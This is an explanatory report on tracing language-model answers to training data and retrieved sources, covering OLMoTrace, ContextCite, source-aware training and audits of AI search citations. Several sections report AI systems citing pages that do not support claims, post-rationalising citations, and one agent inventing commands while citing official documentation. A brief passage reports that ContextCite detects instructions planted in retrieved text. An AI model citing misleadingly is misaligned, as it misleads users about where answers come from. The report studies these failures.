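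These ratings were for an early version of the tool. The researchers then found that GPT-4o's scores mostly agreed with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73), and used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the settings. GPT-4o gave the early version an average of 1.73 for the first document and 1.28 for the top five. In the final version, these averages rose to 1.82 and 1.50, and the first document scored 2 or 3 in 62 of the 98 conversations. Because the researchers tuned the tool on these same conversations, it may do slightly worse on new ones.

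The ratings measure whether a document is on the right topic, not whether it agrees with the answer, so a page that contradicts the answer could score 3. Liu and colleagues also did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so the ratings can't show whether the display would help users tell them apart.

### Highlighted text that no document supports

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, supporting evidence for it, or citations. Ai2 was less careful when it announced Olmo 3, promising that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

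The warning is needed because merging spans can produce a passage that no training document contains. Suppose a model wrongly answers that the Space Needle was built for the 1964 World's Fair. Pages about Seattle may contain "The Space Needle was built for the", while pages about New York, which held a fair in 1964, may contain "was built for the 1964 World's Fair". The tool could merge these overlapping spans and highlight the entire false sentence. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) confirms that a highlighted passage sometimes appears in no single document. Barmina and colleagues wrote their own version of the tool, SimpleTrace, which merges spans only if the combined text also occurs in the training data.

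Stock phrases can also fill the display. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison reports trying the tool on an answer about himself. The model had wrongly credited him with co-founding the AI company Cohere and working at Anthropic. The documents the tool displayed had nothing to do with him. One, about another man, matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". The filter in the second step can't prevent this, because it keeps the rarest spans in each answer even if none is especially rare.

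A user who opens the documents and finds that none of them mentions Willison has a reason to doubt the biography. If the documents do state the claim, the user can check where they come from, as Liu recommends when using the tool to check facts. But ten documents with exactly the same sentence may all have copied it from one page.

### When a match is good evidence of origin

A match is the best evidence of a source when the model is unlikely to have learned the text elsewhere or made it up. For example, a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the later date in the model's fine-tuning examples. These are a likely cause, since ordinary web pages are unlikely to give a false cutoff date for this model. Ai2 then removed such dates from the fine-tuning data for the 32-billion-parameter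 model.

Matching a familiar phrase is much weaker evidence of where the model learned it. In a story in the style of Tolkien, OLMo wrote "I'm going on an adventure", and OLMoTrace matched it to a piece of Hobbit fan fiction. The line is well known from the film of *The Hobbit*, so the model could have learned it from many different pages.

A longer match is less likely to be a coincidence. Barmina and colleagues took sentences that did not occur in full in the training data and looked for the longest part of each that did. These matches averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest was 49. They also cite an experiment in which OLMo 2 continued passages from their openings. It reproduced the next ten tokens about a quarter as often for passages outside its training data as for passages in it. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.02 percent of the passages outside its training data and 0.74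 percent of those in it.

A 50-token match is therefore strong evidence that the model learned the wording from its training data, but such matches are rare in ordinary use. When Barmina and colleagues prompted three models with everyday sentences, fewer than 1 percent of the outputs contained a match that long. Even with sentences chosen to resemble the training data, the longest match averaged at most 18 tokens. These were base models, not fine-tuned as assistants, so the figures for chatbots may differ.

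The long matches were often text that appears in many places, such as software licences and code. In Olmo 3's training data, the first 50 tokens of a long match typically occurred dozens of times, so even a long match may not identify a single source. A model can also produce some long passages without a source, such as the predictable sequences it still produced in the deletion experiment by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, which included a list of consecutive dates in December.

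The lack of a match is also weak evidence that a page had no influence, because a model can learn from a page without repeating its wording. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) examined passages in which the model was nearly certain of each next word, a possible sign of copying. Between 30 and 60 percent of them had no match in the training data. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace's method to OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. It found little verbatim overlap, mostly in the reasoning rather than the final judgment. A user would have learned little from the highlights about where the judgment came from.

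### Renamed code and looser matching

Code provides a clear test of what happens when a model changes some of the words it copies. Programmers and language models often keep the structure of a piece of code but rename its variables to suit a new program. In May 2026, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues tested whether OLMoTrace could still find the source after such changes, in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*.

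Researchers compared OLMoTrace with their own method, HybridSourceTracker. They cut fragments from known files and gave each longer word that appeared at least three times a 20 percent chance of being replaced throughout by a random string. Each method then searched 100,000 files for the original. The researchers scored the methods by mean reciprocal rank, where 1 means the right file always came first.

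| Fragment length | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 30 tokens | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 60 tokens | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 480 tokens | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Renaming weakens exact matching but doesn't defeat it. Each new name breaks up a span that would otherwise match, leaving short pieces that many other files also contain, so the true source often no longer ranks first. Very short fragments rarely contain a renamed word, which is why OLMoTrace did better at 7 tokens.

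HybridSourceTracker first uses a neural network to find the 100 files most similar to the fragment. It then cuts the code into overlapping five-character pieces, turns these into numbers and keeps a selection as fingerprints. The file that shares the largest proportion of fingerprints with the fragment ranks first. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints that overlap its name, so the rest still match.

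The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because only half of its fragments went through the renaming step, while all of OLMoTrace's did. This probably explains little of the gap, since tripling the renaming rate lowered the new method's average score by only about three points out of 100. A bigger limitation is that people, not models, wrote the test code, so the test shows that the method can find a known original, but not that it can find what a model learned from when the model writes something new.

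An exact search can miss a source when the model rewords it. If a model has learned from "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair" and writes "Seattle put up the Space Needle for its 1962 fair", an exact search finds only fragments. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) presents a search that allows for substituted, added and missing words, so it can find sources that an exact search misses. It takes less than 0.3 seconds on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. But the looser the match, the more likely it is that the similarity is a coincidence.

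### Ranking documents by support

*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, Microsoft, May 2026) tests methods that look for the document that supports an answer, even when the two are worded differently. The researchers created FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They trained nine language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and then asked the models questions about them. Because the facts were invented, the models could hardly have learned them anywhere else.

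The researchers also made it hard to find the right article by its wording or topic. They wrote new versions of each article that kept the facts but changed the wording or the surrounding text, and counted these as correct sources. They also wrote decoys that kept the article's subject, style and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that looks only for similar text will tend to rank the decoys highly.

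The researchers compared eleven standard search methods with two of their own. Two of the standard methods measured word overlap, and the other nine compared vectors that represent the meaning of the text. The first new method, SteerFuse, combines a vector comparison with a measure of whether an article moves the model's internal state towards the answer. The second, ScoringModel, is a small neural network trained on pairs of answers and source articles, with decoys and other similar articles as examples of wrong sources. They tested ScoringModel on articles left out of its training.

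The table shows how often a correct source appeared in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. The "best standard method" is whichever of the eleven did best for each model and type of question.

| Type of question | Best standard method | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
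| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

For the two largest models, the word-overlap methods found a correct source at most 0.1 percent of the time. OLMoTrace would not necessarily do as badly, because these methods compare the answer with the whole article, so a short phrase gets a low overlap score even if the article contains it. The eleven methods did not include any influence function or BM25, which did well at finding supporting passages in Chang and colleagues' tests.

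ScoringModel also had the advantage of training on answers whose sources were known. Researchers can produce such answers by inventing articles, but for a real corpus nobody knows which document the model learned a given fact from, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on billions of ordinary web pages.

Ranking documents by how well they support the answer would still help readers more than matching words. Readers can check an answer about the Space Needle against a page that states when it was built, but not against one that only shares the phrase "was built for the". But a ranking always puts some document first, even when none supports the answer. To make users more doubtful of wrong answers, a display would also need to indicate when it had found no good source. This would be possible with calibrated confidence, which Li and colleagues list as future work.

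A document can also support an answer without having caused it. Li and colleagues caution that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim". In FakeWiki, the models trained on the decoys as well as the real articles, so a model could have learned a changed fact from a decoy. The benchmark would then count that decoy as a wrong source even though it caused the answer. The best-matching document might not be the cause, as with the look-alike training images in Dai and Gifford's tests.

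### Why the training data must be available

These methods can show a model's training sources only if someone can search its training data. Most companies keep that data secret, even when they let anyone download the model. Barmina and colleagues had to exclude most downloadable models from their study for this reason. Ai2 names its own models, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as examples with public training data.

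Outsiders without access to a model's training data can search other collections of text. Ai2 reports that Tuhin Chakrabarty's group at Stony Brook University uses infini-gram to trace phrases in books flagged as AI-written. A match in a public collection shows where someone else used the phrase, but it doesn't show that the model trained on that document, because the company may have used different data.

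Gurioli and colleagues want developers to release their training data, or at least an index that people can search. An index would let a company show short extracts without handing over the whole collection. OLMoTrace, for example, first shows 80 tokens around a match and then up to 500 on request. Even extracts can expose personal information or copyrighted text, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Users would also have to trust that the index was complete. If a company left out a newspaper's archive, a search would find no matches from it, even if the model had trained on it.

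## Are the citations in AI search answers faithful?

AI search products cite web pages that they fetch when the user asks a question, so readers can open the sources even if the model's training data is secret. But a link beside a sentence doesn't guarantee that the page supports the sentence or that the model used the page.

### How an answer gets its links

Suppose a user asks an AI search product when the Space Needle was built. The product turns the question into a search, fetches some pages and splits them into short passages. It ranks the passages, labels the best ones, for example with numbers, and adds them to the model's input. The model writes an answer with these labels after its claims, and ordinary software turns the labels into links.

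Each step can break the connection between a claim and its source. The search may return a page with the wrong date, and then an accurate citation supports a false answer. Splitting the page into passages may separate "It opened in 1962" from the heading that identifies the building. If the passage that gives the date ranks sixth and the model receives only five, the model may take the date from its parameters and cite one of the five anyway. The model may also misread a passage, or put one citation after a sentence that makes two claims when the passage supports only one.

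Some systems write the answer first and then search for pages that match it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such links unfaithful by design, because the search that finds them doesn't contribute to the answer. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.) The links may still lead to pages that support the answer, which is enough for a reader who wants to check a date. A model that writes its own citations can cite the pages it used, but it isn't guaranteed to.

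### Copied quotes and written quotes

Developers can reduce some of these errors by controlling how the model quotes. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that does this for Claude models. The software splits the documents a developer supplies into sentences. As Claude writes, it outputs citations in a fixed format, and the software converts each one into the cited sentences and their location in the document.

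When Claude uses Anthropic's citations feature, software copies each quote from the document, so Claude can't misquote it. Anthropic also promises that the feature will cite only documents and locations that the developer supplied. But Claude still chooses which sentence to cite, so it can choose one that doesn't support the claim. It can also leave a claim without a citation. Anthropic warns developers in its documentation to check for this, and adds that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few citations or none.

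In its launch post for the feature, Anthropic (2025) promised references to the passages that Claude "uses to generate responses", but in the documentation it promises passages that "support each claim". The second description fits the mechanism better, since the documentation describes no test of whether Claude would have answered differently without the cited sentence.

The French company Pleias chose another design for Pleias-RAG, a pair of small open models with 350 million and about 1 billion parameters. In *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained the models to write the quotes themselves as part of the answer, which lets the models shorten a quote to the words that matter. Langlais and colleagues found the passages from Anthropic's feature less practical because some were as long as a paragraph and took time to check.

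A model can change a word when it writes out a quote. *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 article from the open-licence organisation Creative Commons, notes that Pleias-RAG cannot fully guarantee that its quotes match the source. A developer could catch altered quotes by searching the cited document for the exact words.

An answer can also quote its sources accurately without addressing the question. Langlais and colleagues asked a Pleias-RAG model about the wife of the chess player Magnus Carlsen and gave it sources that never mentioned her. The model gave details of his biography instead of reporting that the information was missing. The researchers had tried to prevent this by pairing about 5 percent of the training examples with unrelated questions, so that the model would learn to decline to answer.

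### Existence, support and use

These failures call for separate tests:

| Question | How to test it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the cited page exist? | Open the link | The model invents a web address |
| Does the page support the claim? | Read the page | The page describes the Space Needle but gives no date |
| Did the model use the page? | Remove it and run the model again | The model gives the same date just as confidently without it |

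Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if it both supports the claim and affected it. Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. A model can answer "Berlin" from its parameters and then look for a page to cite, which they call post-rationalisation. If it picks a page that names Berlin as the capital, the citation supports the answer but didn't affect it. If it picks a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation neither supports the answer nor affected it.

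Conversely, a model can use a page that doesn't support its answer, for example by misreading it. A page that passes all three tests can still be wrong.

Whether the model used a page matters most when the page is hard to judge, such as a court ruling or a clinical trial. A reader may then trust the answer because it seems to come from the document, and that trust is unwarranted if the model answered from its parameters.

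Small models often fail to use what they retrieve. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) gave models with up to 7 billion parameters passages guaranteed to contain the answer. The models failed to extract it 85 to 100 percent of the time, mostly because they ignored the passage. Adding retrieved text also overturned 42 to 64 percent of the answers the models had got right without it, and the quality of the text made little difference. A removal test would show that such a passage had changed the answer, but not that the model had taken any information from it. These results come from ordinary prompts, and training for the task can help a great deal. In Langlais and colleagues' tests, the smaller Pleias-RAG model was competitive with general models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on a test that required combining facts from two sources.

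### Planting words in other documents

To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a document just because it contained the right words. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, they gave the model five passages of about 100 tokens and recorded which passages it cited for which words.

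They then took a cited phrase, typically two to four tokens long (for example, "Emperor penguin"), and added it to the end of a document that the model had not cited for that phrase. The phrase alone provides no evidence about penguins, so adding it should not make the model cite the document. They ran the model again with the altered document and checked whether the model now cited it for the phrase.

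| Document that received the phrase | Questions tested | Altered document cited for the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only the 63 to 70 percent of cases in which the new answer repeated the original phrase. In the random-document test, for example, the model repeated the phrase in 936 cases and cited the altered document in 116 of them.

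The abstract says that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, which makes the result sound broader than it is. The 57 percent comes from one test condition with deliberately altered documents, so it doesn't estimate how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful. Some documents the model had judged relevant may also have contained real support for the phrase. And a model may cite different passages when its input changes, so some of these citations might have appeared without the planted words.

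The experiment shows that matching words can lead to citations in at least one model built for the purpose. The large difference between random and relevant documents suggests that the topic also affected which documents the model cited. A reader would have trouble spotting this kind of error, because the cited page is about the right subject and contains the right phrase.

### Measuring use with ContextCite

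A more direct approach is to remove parts of the input and measure how the answer's probability changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for many parts at once, usually treating each sentence of the retrieved text as a separate source.

ContextCite keeps a random half or so of the sources, leaves out the rest, and measures the probability that the model would still produce the original statement. It repeats this with different random selections. It then fits a formula that predicts the results from which sources were present:

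$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

Here *f*(*v*) is the probability of the statement, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if not. The weight *w*ᵢ is the source's attribution score. The left side of the formula is called the log-odds.

Suppose the statement is that the Space Needle was built in 1962, and the model receives three passages. Passage A gives the year the tower was built, B mentions that Seattle held a world's fair in 1962, and C lists ticket prices. With invented figures, five runs might look like this:

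| Passages present | Probability of "1962" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.982 | 4 |
| A and B | 0.982 | 4 |
| A and C | 0.953 | 3 |
| B and C | 0.731 | 1 |
| C | 0.500 | 0 |

The weights that fit these results are 3 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, with *b* = 0. A display would therefore list A first, then B, and leave out C.

The example also shows why the method uses log-odds. Removing B lowers the probability by 3 percentage points when A is present, but by 23 points when A is absent. In log-odds, B adds 1 in both cases, so a single weight can describe its effect.

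A passage can have a high weight even if the answer did not depend on it. Without A, the model would still give "1962" a probability of 0.731, so it would probably write the same date. A would therefore not count as a source under Worledge and colleagues' stricter test.

Random removal has an advantage over leave-one-out when two passages repeat the same fact. Suppose the log-odds are 4 if passage A, passage B or both are present, and 0 if neither is. Removing either passage alone changes nothing, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero. A fit to all four combinations gives each passage a weight of 2. The fit is imperfect, because it predicts 5 instead of 4 when both are present, but its weights would be more useful to display than two zeros.

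With three passages, a researcher could try all eight combinations. Real inputs may contain a hundred sentences, which gives far too many combinations to try. Cohen-Wang and colleagues observed that only a few sentences usually matter for any one statement, so they used LASSO, a fitting method that penalises the total size of the weights and sets most of them to zero. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 extra runs were enough, whereas removing the sentences one at a time would take 98.

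These runs take less compute than writing 32 new answers, because the model only has to score text that already exists. The same runs can provide the probability of every sentence in the answer. Each run keeps about half of the sources, so 32 runs process about 16 times as much retrieved text as the original answer did. That is a lot of extra compute for a search service, but a tiny amount compared with retraining, and the runs can be done in parallel.

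The researchers tested ContextCite on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and on Phi-3-mini, a smaller Microsoft model, by having them answer questions and summarise news articles. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or outperformed three other methods: removing one sentence at a time, measuring the model's attention to each sentence, and comparing each sentence's meaning with that of the statement. Up to 256 runs could improve the results further.

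ContextCite can also identify text that manipulated the answer. In tests with hidden instructions planted in the retrieved text, it ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. A display that shows only supporting pages could easily leave such text out.

### Newer ways to trace an answer

Some later methods try to reduce the number of extra runs or divide credit more fairly. Creative Commons describes AttriBoT, which first removes large blocks of text and then examines smaller pieces of the blocks that matter. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, is experimenting with Shapley values for retrieved sources. The fine-tuned models in *Did the Model Use That?* include in their answers an account of what they depended on, but users then have to trust the model's own account.

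Citation errors are harder to trace in deep research agents, which search many pages and write a long report, often by passing notes between several models. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced such errors through one system, AI-Q. In one case, the agent that did the research invented a software procedure, including commands that aren't in the official documentation, and cited that documentation for it. In another, unsupported statistics passed from the research notes into the final report with their citation.

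In the second case, the agent that wrote the final report had copied its notes accurately. A removal test on that agent's input would correctly identify the note as the cause of the statistics, but only comparing the note with the original page would reveal the error. A faithful display for such a system therefore has to trace every step back to a source. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey published in August 2026, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

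### What audits of current products find

Outside auditors usually can't remove a page from a commercial product's input and run the model again. So they test whether citations exist and whether the cited pages support the claims, but not whether the model used those pages.

The most recent large audit covers health questions in Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of its search results. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, submitted 3,611 questions in September 2026 and received overviews for 96.4 percent of them. They used an openly available AI classifier to check the statements against the cited pages. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7 percent of the statements that had citations. Factual claims without a citation made up 20.8 percent of all statements.

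In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages. Overviews also had no citations for 17.6 percent of high-risk questions, where errors could do more harm, compared with 6.4 percent of low-risk ones.

The exact share of supported statements is uncertain because the correction relies on 100 statements that the researchers coded by hand. The questions were also unusually demanding, drawn from a benchmark of realistic medical conversations and averaging 44 words, much longer than a typical search.

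Agnoli and colleagues also found that the accuracy of the overviews, which an AI grader scored against criteria written by physicians, was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported their statements. This is a reason not to treat good citations as a sign of a correct answer. Supported statements may still be more likely to be true than unsupported ones, because the study compared whole overviews, and the criteria covered what a physician would want in the answer, not each sentence in it.

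An earlier audit of AI Overviews found far fewer unsupported claims. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting overviews into 98,020 individual claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0 percent of the claims. They contradicted or conflicted with 4.1 percent and did not address 7.0 percent, though the researchers' software may have missed some of the text on those pages.

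The audits differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. Popular searches are probably easier to answer from the web than long medical questions. Splitting sentences into small claims also raises the share that passes, because one unsupported detail no longer makes the whole sentence fail. The two results therefore don't show that Google's citations got worse between April and September. Xu and colleagues also found that the credibility of the cited sites had little to do with whether they supported the claims, so choosing more reputable sites alone would not fix the citations.

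Deep research products show a similar problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) warns that working links to relevant pages can hide factual errors and give users a false sense of trust. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks. On one, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. On the other, which used 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65 percent for citation quality.

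### Earlier audits of several companies

Audits that compare companies mostly cover older models. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, published in April 2026, Ouyang and Narechania rated 1,517 references collected from nine chatbots in July 2025. They scored the accuracy of each reference from 1 to 4, with 1 for invented or inaccessible pages. ChatGPT averaged 3.25, Claude 3.23 and Gemini 3.19, while Alibaba's Qwen averaged 2.27. One author did most of the scoring, and small differences such as those among the top three mean little. The scores measure whether the referenced material was accurate, not whether it supported the chatbot's claim.

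In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists checked more directly whether sources supported the answers. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised the study with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. The journalists evaluated 2,709 answers that the free versions of four assistants gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 31 percent of the answers. These problems included unsupported claims, missing sources and unverifiable sourcing claims.

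In one of the EBU's examples, Gemini attributed information about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph* that contained none of it. The Radio France segment was real, but it was satire, so even a correct link would have led to a poor source. The study's prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have made some sourcing errors more likely than in ordinary use.

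The AI Disclosures Project, a research group at the Social Science Research Council in the United States, studied missing citations in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper examined 13,929 answers from search-enabled models in March and April 2025 and found that 4,170, or 30 percent, had no citations. In 15.6 percent of cases, the logs showed no website visits, so the model had apparently answered from its parameters even though search was available.

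Leaving out a citation is sometimes more honest than adding one. If a model answers from its parameters, linking to a page it never retrieved would hide where the answer came from. It would be better to tell the user that the answer did not come from a search.

The same spring, Columbia Journalism Review published *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news. Such audits go back at least to 2023, when Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang published *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, but the products they studied are now several generations old.

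### How much depends on design

The best reason for optimism is that some companies did much better than others at the same task:

| Company's system | Answers with significant sourcing problems (EBU) | Answers without citations (Strauss and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | 72% | 92% |
| OpenAI ChatGPT or GPT-4o | 24% | 25% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 11% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15% | not tested |

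The broadcasters counted missing sources as a sourcing problem, so the two columns are not independent evidence of the same fault. The broadcasters also tested the consumer products, while the other study's answers came through programming interfaces, so the consumer apps may have displayed more links. Still, all these companies had access to web search and capable models, and they could have avoided many of the missing citations by displaying the pages they retrieved.

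Strauss and colleagues also compared models' answers to the same questions. For each additional page a model visited, the number of citations rose by 0.19 to 0.45, depending on the system. They attribute the difference to how companies set up retrieval. Creative Commons uses their work to argue that missing attribution is not inevitable with this technology.

That argument is strongest when applied to whether an answer has any links. The logs are less reliable evidence of how many pages a system read without citing. The researchers suspect that OpenAI removed uncited pages from GPT-4o's logs, which would explain why the model seemed to cite nearly every page it visited. About 7 percent of GPT-4o's citations led to pages that did not appear in the logs.

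Adding more links would not necessarily help users. A company could raise its citation count by attaching every retrieved page to every answer, which would make it harder to find the page that supports a particular claim. Few users open the links anyway, so the product has to do more of the checking.

A provider could check each claim against its cited page before displaying the link, and use a method such as ContextCite to find which passages affected the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried combining these checks by asking Llama 3 whether its own answers were correct, showing it either all the retrieved text or only the sentences that had most influenced the answer. On 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, the model was substantially better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones when it saw only the influential sentences. A lack of support in those sentences was a useful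 sign of an error. A search product could use the same signal to remove a link or mark a claim as doubtful, though the experiment tested a model's judgment, not human readers'.

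## Provenance records and models built to track their sources

Developers can document their data as they collect it, or design the model so that its sources stay identifiable, rather than work out the sources after the fact. Documentation describes the data but not individual answers. Models designed this way come closer to explaining an answer, but they either make many mistakes or can only identify very large sources.

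### Records of where data came from

A provenance record states where a dataset or file came from, who made it and on what terms others may use it. For a dataset, this is usually a page listing the sources, collection dates, filtering steps and licence. People often lose these details when they merge datasets and republish them under a new name.

Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 1,858 widely used fine-tuning datasets from 44 collections. Legal and AI experts traced where each dataset came from and which licence applied. They found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70 percent of datasets and that licence labels had an error rate above 50 percent. They also released a tool that writes a card summarising each dataset's sources and conditions. But the audit covered only fine-tuning data, a tiny part of the text a model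 trains on.

Content Credentials do a similar job for single files. They follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program writes a short history of the file, such as when someone took a photograph and whether anyone cropped it. It then computes a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs the history and the hash with a private key. Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If both checks pass, they show who vouched for the history and that the file hasn't changed since, but a signed file can still contain false claims. The credentials are also easy to lose. For example, when a developer converts a signed PDF to plain text for training, the signature no longer matches the result.

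A developer's training-data records might list a travel blog that dates the Space Needle to 1962. The model could have learned the date from that blog. But the records are the same for every answer the model gives, even one about chess or cooking, so they can't show which document shaped its answer about the Space Needle. They would also be the same if the model wrongly answered 1964. The training-data summaries that EU law requires have the same limitation.

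Records are more useful after another method has picked out a document. If OLMoTrace finds the answer's wording in the blog, the record can supply the author, date and licence. The reader can then consider whether the author was likely to know, and the provider can check whether it may display an extract. If ten pages contain the same sentence, their dates may show which one the others copied. This works only if the developer keeps each document linked to its record through every stage of cleaning and filtering.

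### Teaching a model to name its documents

Source-aware training is meant to store this link in the model itself. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tested it on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. They wrote 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people and gave each document an identifier made from pieces of their surnames. A document about people named Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

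The model first trained on all the documents with their identifiers inserted. It then trained on questions, such as where Lora Johnston works, paired with answers and identifiers, but these covered only half of the documents. The researchers tested it on questions about the other half to see whether it could cite documents it had not been trained to cite. Software restricted its citations to identifiers that existed.

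Putting the identifier only once, at the beginning or end of a document, worked poorly. Khalifa and colleagues think this taught the model to connect the identifier with the whole document instead of with each fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8 percent of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of identifier was right for 47.3 percent of those correct answers, so it got both the answer and the source right for about 42 percent of questions.

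Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80 percent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A version that added less text put the identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. This damaged the model's general ability less but made every answer longer. Both versions needed several copies of each document, with the sentences in a different order in each.

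The method did not transfer well to real documents. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented documents, with titles as identifiers. When they simply added the title to each piece of text, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rarely cited the right scientific paper or invented document.

They then used other language models to write two kinds of extra training text. The first was questions that named a document and asked about something in it, with detailed answers. The second was questions that required facts from two to four documents, with answers that gave a document title after each claim. This added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original text. Finally, they trained the model to answer ordinary questions with citations. The table shows the share of citations that were correct.

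| Source of the questions | Qwen 7B, titles only | Qwen 7B, with extra text | Qwen 14B, with extra text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 40.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 33.2% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | 30.8% |

For the first two rows, a citation counted as correct if an automatic checker judged that the document supported the claim. For the last two, the model had to name the specific document the question came from. This rule is slightly too strict, because in a check of one model, 7 percent of examples cited a different document that also supported the answer. Even so, most citations in every row were wrong.

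A model can also learn errors from the extra text. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a generated answer about the film director Jack Arnold places the television series *Alias Smith and Jones* in the 1950s and cites Arnold's Wikipedia page. The series ran in the 1970s.

The model lost general ability mostly because it was trained further on a narrow set of documents. After training only on the invented documents, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.7 to 26.5. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better.) It rose even more, to 32.2, after the same amount of training without titles or extra questions. After further fine-tuning, accuracy on a trivia test was 50.5 percent with the citation training and 50.8 percent without it, compared with 56.0 percent for the original model.

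The longest training run for the 7-billion-parameter model took 320 GPU-hours, a small amount by current standards. The difficulty is scale, since seven times OLMo 2's training data would be about 32 trillion extra tokens. Khalifa and colleagues suggest applying source-aware training only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, since not every document needs to be citable.

### Is a recalled title the cause of an answer?

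A model predicts a recalled title token by token, as it does the answer, so the title can be wrong in the same way. Software can prevent the model from inventing a title, but the model can still choose the wrong one.

The training exercises also reward the model for naming a document that states the fact, whether or not the model learned the fact there. Before Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen model further, for example, the fact that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair had probably appeared many times in its training data. If the model then learns to put the title "Space Needle" after the date, the cited article supports the answer, but removing that article from the further training would probably not change the date.

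Some correct citations may be guesses. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 20.0 percent on the Wikipedia questions without any training on the documents and their titles. Huang and colleagues say this is partly because Wikipedia articles are usually named after their subjects, so a model can often guess the title from the question.

They found better evidence of real learning with the invented documents, whose facts the model could not have known before. They ranked all the titles by similarity in meaning to each question and its answer. In the group where the right title was hardest to guess, it ranked 761st on average, yet 40.0 percent of the model's citations were correct. In the easiest group, the figure was 55.9 percent. The model had therefore learned links between facts and titles, although obvious titles helped.

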